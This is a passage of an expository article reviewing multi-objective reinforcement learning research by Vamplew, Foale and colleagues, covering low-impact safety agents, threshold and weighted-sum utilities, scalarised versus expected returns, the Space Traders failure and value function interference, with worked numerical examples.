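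People must still agree on a formula and on how to compare one person's 6 with another's, so the mathematics does not remove the disagreement. Vamplew and colleagues suggest that the group could instead vote on a set of Pareto-optimal policies, but this takes time and has the known problems of voting systems. They also note that most MORL algorithms are efficient only with a few objectives, typically two to four in published work. One standard theory of human values has ten, and a scheme with one objective per person could need thousands. They knew of no existing MORL agent that combined all these features.

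### Several rewards for language models

Developers of language models already use several reward signals, but they often train on a weighted sum of them, which the Australian group criticises. In one example from the 2024 review, Wu and colleagues scored answers separately for accuracy, relevance and completeness, then combined the scores this way. Rame and colleagues came closer to the group's ideal by training a copy of a model for each objective and blending the copies' internal settings when the model was used, so the balance between objectives could change without retraining.

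*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a more recent example, studies agents that search for information before answering. In its scalar-reward experiments, the reward was the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in finding relevant material, both measured from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always scores higher than a worthless one, however good the search. But an answer rated 0.5 after a perfect search scores 0.75, more than an answer rated 0.7 with no search progress. The researchers chose the weight after using 3,840 saved attempts to check how different values would change the rankings. Rewarding search progress also gave the agent something to learn from when all its answers to a question were equally good or bad.

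This supports the modest point, also made in the 2021 reply, that a second signal can help an agent learn. It gives little support to the claim about alignment, because good searching is mostly a means to a good answer rather than a competing value. The designers also fixed the trade-off and reduced it to one number before training, which is the "weighted combination" that Silver and his co-authors had in mind.

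### Foale's own position

Foale co-authored the 2018 paper, both versions of the reply to Silver and his co-authors, the forum post and the 2024 paper. The forum post is the best guide to his views because it has only three authors. In it, they call multi-objective approaches "essential to developing human-aligned agents" and express concern that researchers as influential as DeepMind's are promoting scalar rewards. Even so, a joint text does not show which arguments were his or how strongly he holds each one.

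Vamplew alone made the statement on existential risk for the Future of Life Institute, *Peter Vamplew*, and the reply to the sceptical commenter on his forum page, also titled *Peter Vamplew*. In that reply, he added that he was not suggesting reinforcement learning was the best way to build AGI.

In March 2023, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. InnovationAus' *Aussie academics join push to pause AI training beyond GPT-4* lists signatories from Australian universities and government agencies, including Vamplew and Dazeley but not Foale. The list dates from the letter's first days, when it had 1,125 signatures. Foale may have signed later, decided against signing or never considered it, so his absence from the list is not evidence of his opinion of a pause.

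## Building such agents and finding their faults, 2021 to 2026

The argument for using several objectives addressed what a safe agent should weigh, but left open how to build one. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues tested agents that pursued one safety objective, low impact, alongside a task.

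Dario Amodei and others had proposed low impact as a safety aim in 2016. A designer cannot list everything a robot should leave alone, but most disturbance is unwelcome whatever the task, so a general penalty for disturbance can cover some of what the designer forgot. The 2021 paper borrows the example of an agent that is told only to win at chess and so could seize other computers to play slightly better.

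### Paying only for the mess that remains

The agents measured impact with a potential function, Φ, which gives every state of the surroundings a number. In the simplest case Φ is 0 when everything is in its original place and −1 when something is not. The impact reward for each step is the change in potential:

impact reward = Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The agent loses a point when it opens a door and regains it when it closes the door. Over a whole run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving a total of Φ(last state) − Φ(first state), so the agent is penalised only for changes that remain at the end. If it instead lost a point for every step on which a door was open, it would also be penalised for doors it later closed.

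In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022) reused the earlier paper's four test worlds. In one of them, an agent must reach a goal by a long corridor or a shorter path with doors. It earns 50 points for arriving and loses one per move. The experimenters judge it by a score hidden from the agent that deducts 10 points for leaving a door open.

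| Route | Moves | Task reward | Impact reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors, left open | 6 | 44 | −1 | 34 or less |
| Doors, closed behind | 8 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Corridor | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

An agent that maximizes only task reward leaves the doors open. The 2021 paper tried several rules that rank objectives by priority. Under one, the agent first tries to keep its impact score at or above a threshold, and only then maximizes task reward. With a threshold of 0, it closes the doors. Earlier low-impact agents had typically used weighted sums, according to *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, a forum post on AI safety.

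A weighted sum can also solve this problem, if the designer finds the right weight. With equal weights, leaving the doors open is worth 43 and closing them is worth 42, so the agent leaves them open. With any impact weight above 2, it closes them. Smith and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. During learning, an agent that added the two rewards had an average hidden score of −0.47, against 3.87 for the threshold agent. When the researchers multiplied the impact reward by ten, the agent that added the rewards scored 5.75 and the threshold agent scored 3.63.

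Thresholds also depend on the scale of the rewards. In a world where the agent must push a box out of its way without jamming it in a corner, the threshold agent's average fell from 10.76 to −14.95 when the impact reward was scaled down to a tenth. Presumably the smaller penalty no longer breached the threshold.

With the original rewards, the threshold agent behaved optimally in all four worlds once it had finished learning, but it had problems before then. In the 2021 tests, such agents sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of breaching the threshold was too high. Smith and colleagues replaced the threshold with a smooth curve that weights losses more heavily than gains. Their agent learned faster in three of the four worlds but did far worse with the box, averaging −10.29.

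Measuring impact from the starting state has another weakness. If a person opened a door during the run, the agent would earn a point for closing it. This problem could not arise in these worlds because the agent was alone in them.

According to the paper's credit statement, Vamplew wrote the software and the first draft and ran the experiments. Foale helped develop the concept and method, made the visualisations and helped edit the text.

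### Small errors and hard thresholds

The tests also exposed a problem the group had not been looking for. An agent's estimates are never exact while it is still learning. These errors do limited harm when the agent maximises a single number. If an error of 0.5 makes the worse of two actions look better, that action is at most 0.5 worse.

A threshold removes that limit. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions that score (10, 5) and (8.5, 6). The utility is the second score, minus 100 if the first score is not above a threshold. The paper prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works with a figure such as 8.8. The first action then has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the second action's first score by 0.5, it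 estimates that action's utility as 6 and chooses it, which gives 99 points less utility than the first action.

### Average results and single runs

Much of the group's later work depends on when the agent applies the utility function. If u is the utility function, E is the average over many runs and r₁, r₂ and so on are reward vectors, the scalarised expected return (SER) and the expected scalarised return (ESR) are:

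SER = u(E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …])

ESR = E[u(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)]

SER suits a delivery company that cares about its average time and fuel use. ESR suits a patient who will have a treatment only once and so cares about their own result, not the average across patients. The two are equal when the utility function is a weighted sum, but they can favour different policies under other utility functions.

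Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021), in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*, examined how chance in a task affects Q-learning, a common way to estimate returns, when the estimates are vectors.

They first used a deterministic environment to show why an agent needs an augmented state that includes a record of its past rewards. A submarine looks for treasure and must not take more than 16 steps. After 13 steps, it is directly above a treasure worth 50, and another worth 124 is six steps away. An agent that ignores the steps it has already taken compares only the next six with the limit, so it goes for the larger treasure and reaches it after 19 steps. It then learns that this direction breaks the limit and ends up choosing one of the low-value treasures near the shore. In twenty runs of each version, the agent that tracked its steps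 learned to collect the treasure worth 50.

When rewards are random, what the agent should record depends on the user's aim. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 1 or 3 on the first objective with equal chance. For ESR, the agent should record the reward it received, because the aim is the best outcome for that particular run. To find the best fixed policy for SER, it should record the average, 2, regardless of which reward it received.

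The paper also described a third aim, to maximise SER while limiting the variation between runs. For example, a fishing company may care about its average catch but still have trouble if it catches a huge amount one week and too little to satisfy its customers the next.

### The space traders' mistake

Random events caused a more serious failure. The group had first reported it in a 2020 preprint, *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. In their Space Traders problem, a ship takes goods from planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg it can fly direct, take a slower indirect route or teleport. The user wants the fastest round trip that succeeds at least 88% of the time.

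The best plan is to fly direct on the way out, which succeeds 90% of the time, and return by the indirect route. But an agent at planet B has already survived the first leg and considers only the risk ahead. The direct return is faster and, on its own, succeeds more than 88% of the time, so the agent always takes it. Two direct legs together would succeed less than 88% of the time, so the agent learns to go out by the indirect route. The resulting plan succeeds exactly as often as the best one but takes longer, so it is not Pareto-optimal. To choose well at planet B, the agent would have to account for the runs in which the ship never got there.

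Kewen Ding looked for a remedy in an honours thesis that Vamplew and Foale supervised, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022). The 2025 paper with Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley developed from that thesis. The table gives the number of runs out of twenty in which each method found the best plan. In every run, the learning rate, which sets how far each new result moves an estimate, shrank to zero during training.

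| Method | Original problem | Altered problem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0 | not applicable |
| Extra penalty for losing the ship | 20 | 0, when the loss comes a step later |
| Statistics gathered across all runs | 20 | 0, when the legs swap their time costs |
| Choosing a whole plan before departure | at least 19 | at least 19 |

The penalty works because the expected loss from a risky first leg is added to the agent's record, so at planet B the agent can tell that it has used up its allowance for risk. If the loss comes one step later, the record is still zero at planet B and the agent makes the old mistake again. The statistics fail because they include the times the agent tried bad actions while exploring, so they underestimate the chance of reaching planet B under the best plan.

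Choosing a whole plan in advance prevents the mistake, but the number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of situations. With three actions available in each situation, there are nine plans for two situations and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, a method from another researcher that usually finds the best plan but needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

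Noise made the agents worse at finding the best plan. With a constant learning rate, standard Q-learning found it in one of twenty runs, and the extra penalty raised this only to ten. Even agents that chose whole plans sometimes finished with the wrong one. In one run, a few lucky trips in a row made taking the direct route on both legs look safe enough to be the best plan.

### Value function interference

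In Space Traders, the agent fails to maximise SER. The next paper, which Vamplew and colleagues first posted in 2024 and revised in April 2026, begins with a failure to maximise ESR that they call value function interference. Their example has three objectives, and the utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two.

| Result | Utility |
|---|---|
| (7, −1, −5) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
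| (7, −5, −1) | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| (7, −3, −3), the average of the two above | 14 − 9 = 5 |
| (8, −3, −3) | 16 − 9 = 7 |

One action gives the first or second result with equal chance, so it is always worth 9. The other always gives (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7. A Q-learning agent stores only the average result of the first action, which it values at 5, so it picks the second action. This is correct for a user who wants the best SER, but it is a mistake for a user who cares about each run. More experience cannot fix it, because the average does not preserve the individual results.

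The experiment covered many settings, with 100 trials of 500 runs at each. With learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the wrong action. Only very high rates helped, because they keep the estimate close to the latest result instead of the average. Such rates are unlikely to work on harder random problems.

Interference can arise even when nothing in the environment is random. In a second version, the agent's first move leads either to a place where it can choose between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), or to one where the better choice gives (8, −3, −3). Because the first two results are equally good, a standard agent picks between them at random, and its estimate for the move that leads there drifts towards their average. The estimate drops below 7 whenever each result makes up between about 15% and 85% of the mixture. A single-number agent never has this problem, because two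 equally good actions have the same number and averaging them changes nothing.

When the agent broke ties by always taking the lower-numbered action instead of choosing at random, it ended with the wrong policy in 1,493 fewer trials, almost 30% of the total. That rule also biases the agent towards the right first move, but the opposite rule still prevented 1,385 errors. Removing the randomness therefore accounted for more than 90% of the gain.

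Some settings still failed in every trial. The authors suspected that the agent kept switching which action it rated best while its estimates settled. To test this, they made one of the tied results worse by as little as 0.0001 on the first objective, and almost every trial succeeded, even with random tie-breaking. This supports their explanation but also suggests that the failure in this example depends on an almost exact tie, which may be uncommon where rewards come from measurements.

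### Overestimation and possible remedies

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns, especially when a neural network or other general formula supplies the estimates. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, an agent that estimates a single number for each action still ranks its actions correctly. The same paper tests whether this holds when the estimates are vectors, using ten Pareto-optimal trade-offs between treasure and time. The test added errors to the true values and checked 1,000 choices for each of three utility functions.

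When every score was off by the same amount, a weighted sum still led to the same choices. With a threshold on time, even small errors caused many wrong choices, and large ones made almost every choice wrong. For example, with a limit of 13 steps, a policy that takes 14 should rank eighth, but adding 2.5 to every score makes it appear to take 11.5 and moves it up to first. A third function, based on the objective that falls furthest short of an ideal, was between the two in reliability. When the errors varied from policy to policy, the weighted sum became less reliable too, but it remained much more reliable than the threshold. Foale and his colleagues criticise the weighted sum for missing good compromises, but it was the most reliable of the three against this kind of error.

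Vamplew and colleagues suggest two remedies for interference. The first is for the agent to learn how likely each result is instead of only the average. If it knows that an action will lead to one of two results, each worth 9, it can work out that the action is worth 9. The second is to return to a single reward, equal to the change in utility after each step. This removes interference and may reduce the harm from overestimation, but it gives up learning many policies at once and explaining choices by objective, which the group claims are two of the main advantages of MORL.

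### Rewards after training ends

In their April 2026 note, Vamplew and Foale pointed out a practical drawback of the augmented state. An agent whose policy depends on its past rewards must keep receiving rewards even after it has finished learning, because it needs them to keep its record up to date. An ordinary agent needs rewards only while it learns, so the designer can switch them off once its policy is fixed.

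In their first example, the utility is the lower of two scores. The first step gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance, and the agent then chooses whether to add (4, 0) or (0, 4). If it knows what it got, it can add the other and always finish with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it doesn't know, it will choose wrongly half the time and finish with (8, 0) or (0, 8), a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

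This doesn't matter in a video game or in online trading, where the software that calculated the rewards is still there, but it can matter a great deal for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or handle liquids may measure success with thermal cameras, motion sensors and accelerometers that nobody would install in a customer's home. Rewards that rely on the inner workings of a simulator are unavailable outside it. Even where the sensors are available, they can break, and the agent then cannot follow its policy although it can still see its surroundings.

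Vamplew and Foale propose substituting a learned model that predicts the reward from the agent's observations and actions. It should be easier to build than chatbot reward models, which have to infer what people want from their judgements, because it can learn directly from the true rewards available during training.

However, a substitute cannot show the agent random outcomes that it cannot observe. In the example, the model would predict (2, 2) for the first step, the average of (4, 0) and (0, 4). An agent trained on true rewards has never encountered that record and may not know how to act on it. The second example adds an opening move that always leads to (3, 3). An agent that can see its rewards should ignore this move because it can always reach 4, but one that cannot see them should take it because 3 is better than an average of 2. The authors therefore advise designers who know that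 the true rewards will be missing later to train the agent with the substitute from the start.

The 2021 impact reward largely avoids this difficulty. Without discounting, its running total is the difference between the current and starting potential, so an agent that can see whether the doors are open doesn't need a record of past penalties.

The note's authorship statement credits Vamplew and Foale in identical terms, each with "Conceptualization of this study" and "Writing - Original draft preparation".

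### From small examples to large systems

One counterexample refutes the claim that a method always finds the best policy, and a reader can check every step of the failure by hand in a problem with two or three decisions. But researchers cannot infer from such a small problem how often the failure would occur in a large system, or how much it would matter there. Neither the interference experiments nor the Space Traders experiments used neural networks.

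Vamplew and colleagues expect larger systems to do worse, because neural networks add errors to the estimates. They also cite a finding that large value-based agents change their choice of best action extremely often during training, which is one of the conditions that produced interference in their example. This is a good reason to run the test on a large agent, but it is not a substitute for running it.

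Ding and colleagues say that their results do not necessarily invalidate earlier MORL research, much of which used weighted sums or aimed at ESR. They recommend looking at methods that adjust the whole policy directly, which avoid the space traders' mistake, and call for larger test problems with more randomness. The need for rewards after training applies whichever method finds the best policy, because it follows from what that policy depends on.

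*It's a matter of timescale* (2026), a later workshop paper that Vamplew co-wrote without Foale, builds on the same ideas. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues argue in it that neither SER nor ESR is sufficient when harm builds up over several periods at once. In their example, three workers share three tasks involving toxic substances, and harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and again at around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 units a day on the worst task, which is safe on any one day but comes to 525 over 30 days. The next most skilled would take in 28, too much even for one day. A good schedule has to account for both limits, which is possible only if someone keeps measuring each worker's dose after the agent has finished learning.
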